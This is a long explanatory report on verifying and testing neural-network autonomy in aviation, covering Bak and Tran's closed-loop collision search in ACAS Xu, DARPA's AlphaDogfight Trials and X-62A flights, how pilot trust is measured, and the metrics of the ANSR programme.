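There are far more ways to begin an encounter than to end one in a collision, so Bak and Tran worked backwards:

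1. Divide all possible collision states into small blocks. With blocks of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees of heading, there are 1,267,200.
2. For each block, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states for which they would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

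Step 3 is difficult because each set of earlier states contains infinitely many inputs. Bak and Tran therefore changed the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before a network runs. This leaves a finite number of inputs to try. They don't have to reason about what happens inside the network, so the method works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs.

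A collision in the rounded system might not occur in the original, so Bak and Tran replay each one with the original networks and, if the aircraft miss each other, make the grid finer and search again. They proved that this process ends with either a collision in the original system or a proof that the rounded system is safe, though that proof does not cover the original.

### What the search found

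The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the first ones also occurred with the original networks.

In one of them, the own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight on. When the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It then causes the collision by continuing to advise right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

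Developers of collision-avoidance systems often simulate many encounters and compare the number of collisions with and without the system. This comparison can hide collisions that the system's advice causes. If 1,000 encounters end in a collision without the system and 100 with it, the system has cut the risk by 90%, even if 20 of the 100 happened only because of its advice.

Another collision occurs in a 159-second encounter with a slow intruder. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Both values mean straight behind, but as inputs they are as far apart as possible. After 142 seconds, the angle jumps from one end of the scale to the other, and the advice flips from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A check on intruders straight ahead could not have revealed the problem. Designers could avoid the jump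 by describing the intruder's position with two coordinates instead of an angle, as HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of the system, does.

In many of the collisions, the aircraft using ACAS Xu was slow and the intruder was fast, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe when the ACAS Xu aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million blocks. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks bring the aircraft within 498.5 feet of each other, which is 1.5 feet inside the limit.

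The proof covers speeds that few unmanned aircraft reach, since a thousand feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe at one slower pair of speeds, exactly 200 feet per second for the own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. They chose these speeds to compare their method with an earlier analysis of HorizontalCAS, which had taken 227 hours of processor time. Their own analysis used larger networks and took about a minute.

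Both proofs check for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,100 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,200 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone undetected. Since the proofs cover every starting distance, starting the aircraft slightly closer together or farther apart would probably expose most such cases, but this argument is not a proof. Bak and Tran suggest a standard way to extend the analysis to continuous time.

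The difference between the rounded and the original system is easier to deal with, because an engineer can install the rounding step in the aircraft. The proof then applies to the software the aircraft runs, as long as its other assumptions hold. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table again, but uses only as much memory as the networks.

### A million and a half clean runs

An earlier team had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which were based on statistics of real manoeuvres and included sensor noise, and found a collision probability of about one in 10,000. That figure is an indication of average risk, but it cannot separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the networks. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in each of two settings to see how many collisions random testing would find under their own ideal conditions. They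 drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range. In the first setting, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, and in the second, one is climbing or descending towards the other's altitude.

| | Same altitude | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collision rate | about 1 in 88,000 | about 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, random runs | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
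| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Collisions are rarer with converging altitudes because the aircraft have to be close horizontally at the moment they reach the same height. An average of 0.07 collisions per batch over 100 batches means seven collisions in total, so at least 93 batches had none. A Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, also gives a probability of about 93% ($e^{-0.07}$) that a batch is collision-free. Because the estimate is based on only seven collisions, the true share of collision-free batches could plausibly be anywhere between 87% and 97%.

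Suppose a tester runs one batch in this setting and sees no collisions. The formula for failure-free trials gives a collision rate below about two in a million, with 95% confidence. That conclusion is correct, since the actual rate is about 40 times lower. But the tester would be wrong to conclude that the system never causes a collision, or that nothing in its design needs fixing. The tester would need about 64 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

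The bound also holds only for encounters sampled in the same way. Bak and Tran sampled speeds uniformly between the limits, while a real aircraft keeps to a narrower band. In the same-altitude collisions, the own aircraft flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the slow and fast aircraft, but its averages are clear.) A drone that always flies at 100 to 200 feet per second covers one-eleventh of the range they sampled for the own aircraft. If most of the collisions occur at those speeds, the drone's collision rate could be around ten times the average.

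Random runs can mislead even when they find plenty of collisions. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, the own aircraft never collided when flying faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second, a speed that a tester might reasonably have declared safe based on the random runs.

### Was it a good benchmark?

Tools for ACAS Xu have gone from taking two days to taking two seconds, a speedup of 86,400 times, which is more than better hardware alone is likely to explain. The methods also work on other networks. The contest now includes the small taxiing network joined to its picture generator, and nine tools solved all 60 of its instances. The largest network in the contest that α,β-CROWN handled completely is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though many of those instances allow only some of the pixels to change.

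Some of the gain on ACAS Xu itself probably comes from developers' familiarity with the benchmark. The 45 networks and ten properties have been public since 2017, and developers can adjust their tools to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future contests.

Bak and Tran's search doesn't depend on any of this progress. It only has to run the networks, so somebody could probably have found the collisions soon after 2017. Instead, most researchers worked on the question that the benchmark scored, which was about single outputs. They answered it faster and faster while the aircraft's safety remained largely unexamined.

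But Bak and Tran could do their analysis only because the networks were public. They needed no permission from a manufacturer, and they released their own code so that others could check the collisions. Outsiders cannot examine the aircraft in DARPA's live taxiing exercise this way. Bak also helps organise the contest, so the criticism came from within the community that built the benchmark. On balance the benchmark was worth having, although its users should have moved on to closed-loop questions sooner.

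### Contests with the vehicle included

The ARCH workshop, on verifying systems that combine software with physical motion, has a separate contest category for neural-network controllers. The category predates Bak and Tran's paper, so it was a response to the limits of open-loop testing, not to the collisions it reported. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category as complementary to VNN-COMP. Its eighth round, in 2026, tested four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers deliberately do not rank the tools.

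Open-loop work has been useful here. One of the four tools, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops by adding a model of the vehicle's motion. Another, CORA, has been entered in both contests. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation, then tries to prove that none exists.

One of the benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises the pilot to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with 100 hidden neurons each. A collision means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The horizontal motion is reduced to a countdown, which leaves three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the own aircraft's climb rate and the time remaining. (Sasaki and colleagues give the advised climb rates as 1,500 or 2,500 feet per second, which would be supersonic. They must mean feet per minute.)

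VerticalCAS is simpler than the problem Bak and Tran tackled, but more realistic in that it gives the pilot some freedom, whereas they assumed that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly. After "clear of conflict", for example, the pilot may keep the current climb rate or accelerate up or down at one-eighth g. A proof has to cover every sequence of such choices.

The tools don't always analyse the same system. In most of the benchmarks, the controller reads the vehicle's state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. The tool immrax can only handle controllers that react continuously, so it analyses a continuous version instead. For a collision-avoidance system that updates once a second, the delay between readings could determine whether the aircraft turns in time.

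Another limitation is the narrow range of starting conditions. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another at a speed of about 30, presumably in metres per second, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The tool must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. That distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or 52 metres at the starting speed. The following car's starting speed may vary only between 30 and 30.2, and its starting position by one metre. A proof covers every run within those limits, but not runs with the same car starting at 25 metres per second. In Bak and Tran's collisions, by comparison, the speed of the aircraft using ACAS Xu ranged from 111 to 964 feet per second.

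## Dogfighting as a test of trust: from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The collision-avoidance networks became a popular benchmark because software can check them against a written property. DARPA chose the dogfight as the challenge problem for *Air Combat Evolution* (ACE), a programme it announced in May 2019, because it wanted to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy. In a dogfight, fighters manoeuvre within sight of each other until one can shoot.

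The programme needs trust because a pilot who keeps checking what the software is doing can't do the job DARPA expects of them, however well the software flies. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's official page, one pilot would direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit of a crewed one, choosing the strategy, targets and weapons while software handled the manoeuvres.

### Why a dogfight

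DARPA argued that dogfights are easier to automate than they look because the range of possible solutions is bounded, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA's ACE Wants To Automate Dogfighting To Empower AI*. A dogfight involves two aircraft that obey known physics, each with a handful of controls. The agency expected it to be harder to persuade a pilot to rely on the resulting system.

Pilots also already accept a way to score dogfights, so nobody has to invent a number, as with "ample time" on Neema's imaginary ship. Each pilot tries to point the aircraft's nose at the opponent and to stop the opponent from doing the same. New fighter pilots learn this as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, according to DARPA (2019). Any of them can watch an agent, the software that flies the aircraft, and form an opinion of it, but few could do the same with a proof about 16,384 cells of a runway.

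DARPA planned to make the tests more realistic in steps, from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and finally "operationally representative aircraft", according to the notice to bidders reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the small aircraft would include a propeller-driven one and a miniature jet, so that the agents would learn to distinguish the abilities of the two types. Tests with full-size aircraft would progress from one fighter against one to two against two.

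For the last step, DARPA wanted to return to simulation, using data from the live flights in battles with many aircraft of different types, because nobody can stage an air campaign as an experiment. A dogfight between two aircraft is a proxy for one small part of this much larger problem.

DARPA had given Assured Autonomy bidders a table of illustrative targets. In its public summary of ACE, DARPA promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust but gives no numerical target.

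### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before the main programme began, DARPA ran a public competition to attract developers who did not usually work for the Pentagon. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019) sets out the plan. Entrants had to join a research consortium for $500 a year but could take part without bidding for ACE. Over 24 weeks they would face three opponents of increasing ability. The first would have limits on its engine power, g-forces and manoeuvres, the second only on its engine power, and the third would have no limits. In the third event, entrants would also fight each other and human pilots.

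The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and the opponents. DARPA selected eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron had about 30 employees, according to The War Zone.

The final event took place on 18–20 August 2020. It was meant for an audience in Las Vegas, but because of the pandemic APL hosted it online and streamed it to the public (DARPA, 2020). On the first day, each team's agent fought five APL opponents. The agents then played a round-robin tournament, and the best four met in semi-finals and a final on the last day. Heron's agent won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

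Five wins out of five is a small sample. If the fights were independent and equally hard, the formula for failure-free trials gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the agent's chance of not winning the next one. The agent also faced only one pilot. GTRI, a Georgia Tech institute that competed, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in a pilot's usual surroundings.

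The 5–0 score did not distinguish the best agent from the second best, either. Lockheed Martin's second-place agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, according to its developers' paper. At least in this simulator, matches against other agents were a harder test than matches against human pilots.

### What the simulator rewarded

Fighter pilots normally try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Heron's agent won by flying at its opponents and shooting from the front. GTRI reasonably considered this evidence of how much the agent had learned on its own, but the simulator's rules also explain much of this behavior.

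Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the paper by the Lockheed Martin team, describe those rules. Nobody fired a simulated bullet. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone that extended from the opponent's nose, at a distance $d$ of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

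The cone had an angle of two degrees, so its width depended on the distance:

| Distance | Width of the cone | Damage per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 105 ft | 0 |
| 2,000 ft | 70 ft | 0.4 |
| 1,000 ft | 35 ft | 0.8 |
| 500 ft | 17 ft | 1.0 |

An aircraft lost the fight when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

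Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one of them keeps the other in its cone all the way. The total damage is

$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

At 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, a head-on pass through the zone lasts 1.4 seconds and causes 0.71 units of damage. The aircraft would need 0.9 seconds to cause the same damage from 1,000 feet behind its opponent. Getting behind a good opponent can take much of a fight, so a head-on pass caused a lot of damage for little effort.

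Both aircraft get this opportunity at the same moment, and the one that aims more accurately gains more from it. Here the simulator gave the agents a large advantage. It supplied the opponent's position, velocity and orientation without sensor noise, and the agents could adjust their controls 50 times per second. That allows about 70 corrections in a 1.4-second pass, while a person who needs a quarter of a second to react has time for about five. The simulator also supplied the opponent's remaining health, which is useful for deciding whether to risk another exchange of fire.

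Giving the agent exact information is a legitimate simplification for testing manoeuvring separately from sensing, and one of DARPA's later programmes also runs some tests with perfect perception. But it makes the match against a human pilot hard to interpret. Banger had to find his opponent by eye, so the score reflects both the agent's skill at manoeuvring and the advantage of never losing sight of the other aircraft.

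The simulator also left out most of what discourages head-on attacks in a real fighter. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target, whereas the agent only had to point at the target's current position. The simulator had no missiles, which a real opponent might fire long before the range closed to 3,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways to lose, although aircraft 500 feet apart and closing at 1,760 feet per second have less than 0.3 seconds to avoid one. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the agent in the simulator had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

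Even the built-in reward favoured aggression, because it counted the damage an agent dealt but not the damage it took, although being shot down ended the chance to deal more. It gave nothing for flying smoothly or getting close to the opponent. Pope and colleagues found it too sparse to learn from, since an untrained agent might never get an opponent into its cone and so never receive a reward. They used expert knowledge to design additional rewards, and trained three policies for different parts of a fight. A fourth policy chose among them. Their agent therefore learned partly from its developers' idea of good flying, which was a proxy for winning.

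### Twenty-one flights

In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Engineers can change the jet's handling to imitate other aircraft. The agents flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time, said there were no major problems but some results differed from those in simulation. Comparing simulated and real scores for the same manoeuvres, as some robotics researchers do, would show how large these differences are.

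According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. That pace is impressive because changes to flight-critical software usually need long reviews.

The flights provide limited evidence of reliability. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that they never had to take over. Even if that is true of all 21 flights and the software had stayed the same throughout, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a takeover would be 13% per flight. But the team changed the software and flew several agents with different abilities, so the 21 flights were not repeated trials of a single system.

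In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. MeriTalk reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, aircraft on a collision course would close the distance in 1.1 seconds.

If an agent had to keep such a distance and break off every head-on pass at 2,000 feet, it would score damage only between 3,000 and 2,000 feet under the AlphaDogfight scoring rule. Its total would fall from $1250/v$ to $200/v$, a loss of 84% at any speed, since $v$ cancels out. An agent that depended on head-on attacks in the simulator would need different tactics on an aircraft with people in it.

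Hefron and James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News (2024) that the agents had performed well, but declined to say how often they had beaten the human pilot. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat.

If so, the number of wins matters less than it seems. A win over a pilot who has to obey safety rules in a planned series of test manoeuvres would be hard to compare with a 5–0 result in a simulator anyway. For Hefron's purpose, the useful figures would be how often an agent broke a safety rule or a flight limit, and how close it came at other times. Knowing that the safety pilots never had to take over is a weak substitute, because whether they take over also depends on how willing they are to wait.

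The real aircraft tested things that the simulator could not. The agent's commands had to pass through real flight-control software, with its delays, to an engine and control surfaces that don't respond exactly as modelled. The agent also had to cope with turbulence and limited onboard computing power. Above all, the flights tested the organisation. Engineers had to change the software quickly without making the aircraft unsafe, and they sometimes loaded new versions while it was in the air. Pilots had to agree to sit in it while the agent flew, and to fly other aircraft towards it. By the end of 2023, the team had better evidence for the safety of its testing procedure than for the safety of any particular agent.

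### How to measure trust

A spectacular demonstration can increase pilots' trust by convincing them of something false. Around the time of the 2020 final, one organiser told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would consider the event a success if it convinced "just a couple pilots". The 5–0 result probably raised many viewers' confidence in AI fighters, although the winning tactic depended on exact information and the absence of safety rules.

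Calibration is the more useful goal in DARPA's list. Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on a system where it works and step in where it doesn't. Suppose an agent flies 100 engagements and makes a dangerous mistake in ten of them. One pilot intervenes five times but corrects only one mistake. Another intervenes 18 times and corrects nine mistakes, with nine needless interruptions. If researchers measured trust by how seldom a pilot intervenes, the first pilot would score much higher, even though the second pilot's trust is much better calibrated.

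ACE's researchers needed to study pilots before they had a jet that an agent could fly, so at the University of Iowa they used an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, as another stand-in. The pilot being studied sat in the rear seat and worked on battle-management tasks while the aircraft manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as the software directed, so to the pilot in the back it felt as if the AI were flying.

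Pilots' behaviour is one source of evidence in such an experiment. Pilots who keep looking out of the window to check the manoeuvres have less attention for their own task, and researchers can compare the time spent on each. This measure has good construct validity for ACE because the programme aims to let pilots attend to the larger battle. But pilots may look outside out of habit or because the task on the screen is dull, so researchers need to compare these results with the same pilot's behaviour when a trusted colleague is at the controls.

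Cockpit sensors can record physiological signals, such as heart rate, many times a minute without interrupting the pilot. But a hard turn raises heart rate whoever is flying, so the signal reflects physical strain as well as anxiety. The researchers again need a human-flown turn at the same g-force for comparison.

Questionnaires are the most direct method, since people state how far they would rely on the system and for what. They can separate trust in the agent's flying from trust in its judgement, which neither gaze nor heart rate can do. But people answer after the event and may say what their superiors hope to hear. Pilots can also report high trust and then keep a hand next to the switch, so researchers learn more by combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour than by using either alone.

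These instruments measure only the pilot, so they can't show whether the trust is justified, which also depends on how often the agent fails and under what conditions. Researchers could estimate this by comparing pilots' predictions with the agent's record. For example, they could ask a pilot before each engagement whether the agent will keep its distance, then check whether it does. The agent would have to fail sometimes during the study. Otherwise, a pilot who trusts it completely would look perfectly calibrated, and researchers wouldn't learn whether that pilot would notice a mistake.

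Winning, safety and justified trust are three different things. Heron's agent won with attacks that would have endangered both aircraft in real life. An agent that turns away from every opponent could be safe but lose every fight, so a pilot would be justified in trusting it to avoid a collision but not to win. The X-62A programme reported a good deal about safety, withheld its results on winning, and does not appear to have published a trust score for the 2023 flights.

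Pilots may be especially likely to confuse these properties because they know how human skill develops. Someone who dogfights well has usually spent years learning to fly in bad weather, handle emergencies and recognise friendly aircraft. An agent that learned only to dogfight may have none of those abilities. The dogfight was attractive as a challenge problem partly because pilots can judge it from experience, but that experience may also lead them to infer too much from an agent's performance.

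In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while an AI agent piloted it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Afterwards Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons. His willingness to fly was good publicity for the programme's safety record, but an hour of manoeuvres against a known partner does not test whether an agent can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

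### After the dogfight

DARPA defends dogfighting as a means of training, against critics who have long argued that it is obsolete because modern fighters can detect and shoot at each other from far beyond visual range. The agency called the dogfight "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined", and argued that an AI, like a new pilot, has to master the basics before taking on more complex tasks. Officials repeated the argument after the 2023 flights, describing dogfighting as a way to start integrating AI into flight operations in general.

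The reply is more convincing for the testing procedure than for the agents. The team learned how to update agents, supervise them from the cockpit and approach another aircraft in safe steps, which are useful skills in any kind of air combat. A pilot who learns to dogfight also acquires judgement that carries over to other missions, but a network trained on two visible aircraft whose exact positions were known may have learned nothing about uncertain radar contacts.

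In November 2022, shortly before the first X-62A flights, DARPA invited bids for its next programme, *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* (AIR), which deals with multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI 'reinforcements' to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), the agency asked bidders to address integrated sensors, uncertainty and deception, which earlier work had avoided. These are largely the parts of air combat that AlphaDogfight had removed.

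The X-62A has also moved on to other tasks. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin acknowledged an experiment in which onboard AI evaded a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). In a test campaign that April, AI agents used infrared sensor data to fly the aircraft towards a live airborne target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

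This removes the most important advantage the agents had in the 2020 simulator. A single infrared sensor detects a target's heat and gives its direction but cannot directly measure its distance, so the agent has to act on incomplete information. Lockheed Martin describes the intercepts as successful but does not give the number of attempts. Twenty-seven successes out of 27 would support a failure rate below about 11%, while 27 out of 60 would mean that more than half the attempts failed. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight if the target doesn't try to escape.

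In parallel, the Test Pilot School tested a third party's agent and stronger safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. With such rules, the safety claim depends less on the agent, much as it does with a runtime monitor. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links.

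AIR made its first autonomous flight in July 2026, on a different aircraft. Aerospace America reported that a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in a modified F-16, handed control to the software and then took back control to land. Valpiani, now a brigadier general and AIR's manager, said the programme differs from its predecessors because it uses "operationally representative aircraft". The 2019 notice had used the same phrase for ACE's final stage, but the X-62A only partly met that description because it had adjustable handling and special safety systems.

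According to DARPA, Valpiani also said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war. The agency had set out to increase that trust seven years earlier. One contractor's work on AIR runs through 2028, and DARPA plans to move from single aircraft to groups. After the F-16s, it intends to transfer the software to an uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board to switch it off.

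## Metrics in three later DARPA programmes: ANSR, LINC and ASIMOV

Before ACE's agents first flew a real jet, DARPA had invited bids for two more programmes on reliable autonomy. *Learning Introspective Control* (LINC, 2021) deals with vehicles that are damaged or modified in use. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (ANSR, 2022) deals with a drone that scouts a city by itself. In 2024 DARPA added ASIMOV, which tries to measure how ethically difficult a task is for an autonomous weapon. ANSR is the most direct successor to Assured Autonomy, because DARPA designed it to fix the brittle components that kept triggering the older programme's fallbacks.

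### ANSR: scouting a city alone

DARPA attributed the brittleness to the way neural networks ignore background knowledge and treat each observation as unrelated to the others. It proposed combining networks with symbolic software, which works with explicit facts and rules. Such a hybrid could, for example, reject a detection that puts a car inside a wall.

The guiding problem is an autonomous reconnaissance mission over a dense, busy city. After a soldier marks an area of interest, the drone decides where to look, avoids collisions, distinguishes fighters from civilians, and builds a *common operating picture*, a continually updated account of who and what is where. Soldiers now do this by entering the area themselves or by steering a drone and watching its video. DARPA also wanted the drone to carry an "effects payload" that would be released under human supervision, and used this to justify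 demanding strong guarantees.

In the 18-month first phase, DARPA split the mission into three threads and gave each one part of the solution for free:

| Thread | What the software has to do | What it can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Decide where to fly, safely | Perfect perception |
| Understanding | Recognise objects and activities | Safe flying, guided by a human |
| Operating picture | Combine and analyse what the drone has seen | Perfect perception and safe flying, guided by a human |

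The second and third phases last 15 months each. The second joins the threads into a complete mission, and the third ends with live exercises at military sites, where soldiers give feedback.

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the simulator that Systems & Technology Research (STR) and Microsoft built for the programme. In the manoeuvre thread, the simulator reports a target's true location as soon as the target enters the frame of one of the drone's cameras. For the perception software, a planner works out in advance flight paths that guarantee a view of the target.

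Each arrangement makes the other half of the job easier than it will be on the mission. The manoeuvring software is rewarded for getting a car in the frame, even if a real detector would have needed a closer look. The perception software is tested only on paths that bring the car into view. Suppose the planner brings 90% of targets into view, and the perception software recognises 80% of the targets on its guaranteed paths. Multiplying the two gives an expected 72% for the joined system. But if the planner's own views are worse, and the software recognises only half the targets in them, the system will find 45%. False alarms can reduce this further, because they send the drone to the wrong street and use up its time.

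Separate threads are still useful for locating a fault. Fremont and colleagues did something similar with TaxiNet when they gave its controller the true position, and every failure disappeared. But a thread's score doesn't measure how that part would perform in the full mission, because the parts change each other's inputs.

The simulated setting was also easier than a dense city. For the programme's first evaluation, Keno and colleagues produced more than 9,000 scenario variations, with different flight paths, snow, fog, dust, wind and camera noise, all set in one suburban neighbourhood from an earlier project. The drone had to search an area or a route for particular vehicles. Keno and colleagues planned to move to a denser city, add following and avoiding to the drone's tasks, and model its flight more accurately before live tests on a small drone such as ModalAI's Sentinel.

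### Tenfold better than what?

DARPA wanted "an order of magnitude improvement over current baselines" for both single components and the whole system. Its reference system was a remotely piloted drone with the best networks of the time. DARPA expected these networks to recognise about 60% of objects after a moderate amount of training, and 30–40% of activities at best.

The tenfold target cannot apply to accuracy itself, because no system can recognise 600% of objects. If it refers to errors, the drone has to cut them from 40% to 4% for objects and from at least 60% to 6% for activities, which is very demanding. For a quantity without a ceiling, such as square metres searched per minute, a tenfold increase may be much easier to reach. Teams working towards "tenfold" could therefore be attempting tasks of very different difficulty.

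Results from a team at Monash University in Australia, one of the ANSR developers, show how much the choice of measure matters. In *NEUSIS* (2024), Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in STR's 500-by-500-metre neighbourhood. A car counted as found if the drone reported it within five metres of its true position. The researchers compared their system, NEUSIS, with a standard object detector and a standard route planner, which they say were originally selected for the ANSR programme.

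| Measure | Baseline | NEUSIS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 29.6% | 61.8% | 2.1 times |
| F1 score, reports during the mission | 11.4 | 54.1 | 4.7 times |
| F1 score, final report | 4.4 | 52.1 | 11.8 times |
| Time to find the first car | 78 s | 61 s | 1.3 times |

(An F1 score combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of targets reported. A perfect score here is 100.)

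NEUSIS exceeds a tenfold target on the final report but falls far short of it on everything else. Its lead on the final report is large mainly because the baseline did so badly. The baseline located a car by drawing a box around it and measuring the distance to whatever was at the centre of the box. When the Monash team tried this crude method in an early version of their own system, it scored 5.4. Averaging the positions of all the visible points on the car, with no other changes, raised the score to 25.3. If the same change had raised the baseline's score to about 25, NEUSIS would have scored roughly twice as high as the baseline instead of twelve times as high.

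The drone did find twice as many cars, and the symbolic part of the system, which keeps a running estimate of where each car is and discards impossible detections, contributed substantially to that gain. Adding this part to NEUSIS raised the share of cars found from 40.3% to 61.8%. With the baseline's route planner instead of the team's own, adding it raised the share only from 36.2% to 36.3%. Testing it only with the baseline's planner would have made it look almost useless, which is another reason to be careful with scores from separate threads.

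These are the developers' own results, in a simulator, and NEUSIS started each mission with an exact three-dimensional map of the walls, trees and roads. A drone over an unfamiliar city would have to make do with an older or rougher one. (*Shrinking POMCP* (2024) presents another search planner for the same simulator, so outsiders will at least be able to compare methods on similar ground.)

### Losing less than 5%

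DARPA's other headline target concerns robustness. A red team, meaning testers who act as opponents, changes the scenes from those used in training, for example by altering how people and vehicles move or which types appear. It then measures how much performance the system loses. The target is a loss below 5%. If $S_0$ is the score on the original scenes and $S_1$ the score on the changed ones, the natural reading is

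$$\text{loss} = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}$$

Three invented systems show what this leaves out:

| System | Original scenes | Changed scenes | Loss | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% | 6.7% | No |
| B | 40% | 39% | 2.5% | Yes |
| C, which guesses among five activities | 20% | 20% | 0% | Yes |

System A misses the target although it scores more than twice as high as B on the changed scenes. System C is perfectly robust because its output does not depend on the scene. Whether a system meets the target can also depend on whether "5%" means a share of the original score or percentage points. A drop from 30% to 26% is four percentage points, or about 13% of the original score.

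DARPA set both goals together, but the tenfold improvement rules out systems like B and C only if the baseline is strong enough. Suppose the baseline finds 3% of the targets in a city, and the new system finds 30%, or 29% after the red team has changed the scenes. The new system is ten times better and its score falls by only 3.3%, so it meets both goals while missing 71 of every 100 targets in the changed scenes. Against a baseline that finds 15%, the same system would be only twice as good. Setting a minimum score on the changed scenes in advance would prevent this.

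The loss also depends on how hard the red team tries. In STR's simulator, light snow can hide a car's colour. If the task is to find a red sedan and no person could tell from the pictures that it is red, a drop in the score is weak evidence about the software. Showing the same scenes to human observers would separate impossible cases from difficult ones. If the changes are too mild, a small drop is weak evidence that the software is robust. DARPA chose well in asking for changes to what happens in the scene instead of tiny changes to pixel values.

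Detecting a 5% loss also takes many tests. If a system succeeds on 90% of missions, detecting a fall to 85.5% with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 650 missions on the original scenes and as many on the changed ones. A simulator can easily run that many. In a live exercise with 20 missions of each kind, one extra failure lowers the measured success rate by five percentage points, so a system could meet or miss the target by chance. Live exercises are better suited to checking whether the drone behaves as the simulator predicted.

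### Attacking a safety claim

DARPA asked the red team to look for an average loss and also to probe the validity of the teams' assurance claims. The second test differs from the first because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim.

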